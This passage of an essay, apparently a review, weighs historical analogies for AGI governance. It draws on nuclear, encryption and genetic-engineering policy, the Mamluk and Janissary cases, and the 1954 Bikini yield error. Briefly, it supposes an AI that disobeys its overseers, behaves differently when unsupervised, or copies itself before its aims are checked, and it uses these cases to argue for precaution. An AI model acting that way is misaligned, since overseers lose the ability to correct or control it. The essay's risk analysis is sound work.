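| Not very dangerous | The internet | Fund research and leave most standards to private bodies |
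| Dangerous but cheap to build | Genetic engineering | Build agreement among researchers, and avoid the mistakes made with encryption |

Vermeer sensibly starts from features and picks the comparison afterwards. This turns a quarrel about analogies into questions that people can investigate, such as whether dangerous models will always need specialised chips. His cautions are useful too. He doubts that a pause in AI development would hold without agreement about the risks, since even some who signed a call for one in 2023 ignored it.

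However, none of his four technologies makes decisions, so the policies mainly concern what people might do with AI. Studying the Mamluks and the Janissaries would produce a different list. It would raise the questions of who could restrain the new force if it disobeyed, and whether that protection was in place before anyone needed it, as it was when Mahmud II moved against the Janissaries. The list would also include testing how a system behaves when its usual overseer is gone. International inspectors could make such tests compulsory, but the idea for them would not come from the history of uranium.

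### What "no precedent" supports

The lack of a close precedent for AGI does not justify either alarm or reassurance, because without comparable cases we do not know how often such a thing ends well or in disaster. Nothing shows that humanity could cope with AGI, but most new things are harmless, so novelty alone is poor evidence of danger. The long record of inventions that never took over is equally poor evidence of safety if they were safe because they could not make decisions.

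Makrehchi writes, somewhat reassuringly, that history offers no examples of true singularities, only rapid changes that institutions eventually absorbed. One of his examples is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyages. But the institutions that absorbed it were largely European, and a history of successful adjustment depends on who is left to write it. The Aztec and Inca states did not survive to adapt, and the people who lost were the ones in the position we now fear being in with AGI.

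During the Second World War, some physicists wondered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. There had been no earlier atomic explosions to learn from, so they calculated how fast such a fire would lose energy and correctly found that it could not keep burning. In 1954 American weapons designers used a similar kind of calculation to predict the yield of a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

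Both predictions relied on reasoning about causes, and the physics was far better understood than the motives of AI systems are now. The mistake in 1954 was terrible for the people it harmed, but the designers could still correct their next calculation. Precaution about AGI is therefore easiest to justify where people might be unable to correct a mistake, such as letting a system maintain and copy itself before anyone can reliably check its aims. That argument depends on what the system could do and whether people could reverse it, rather than on how many precedents AGI has.
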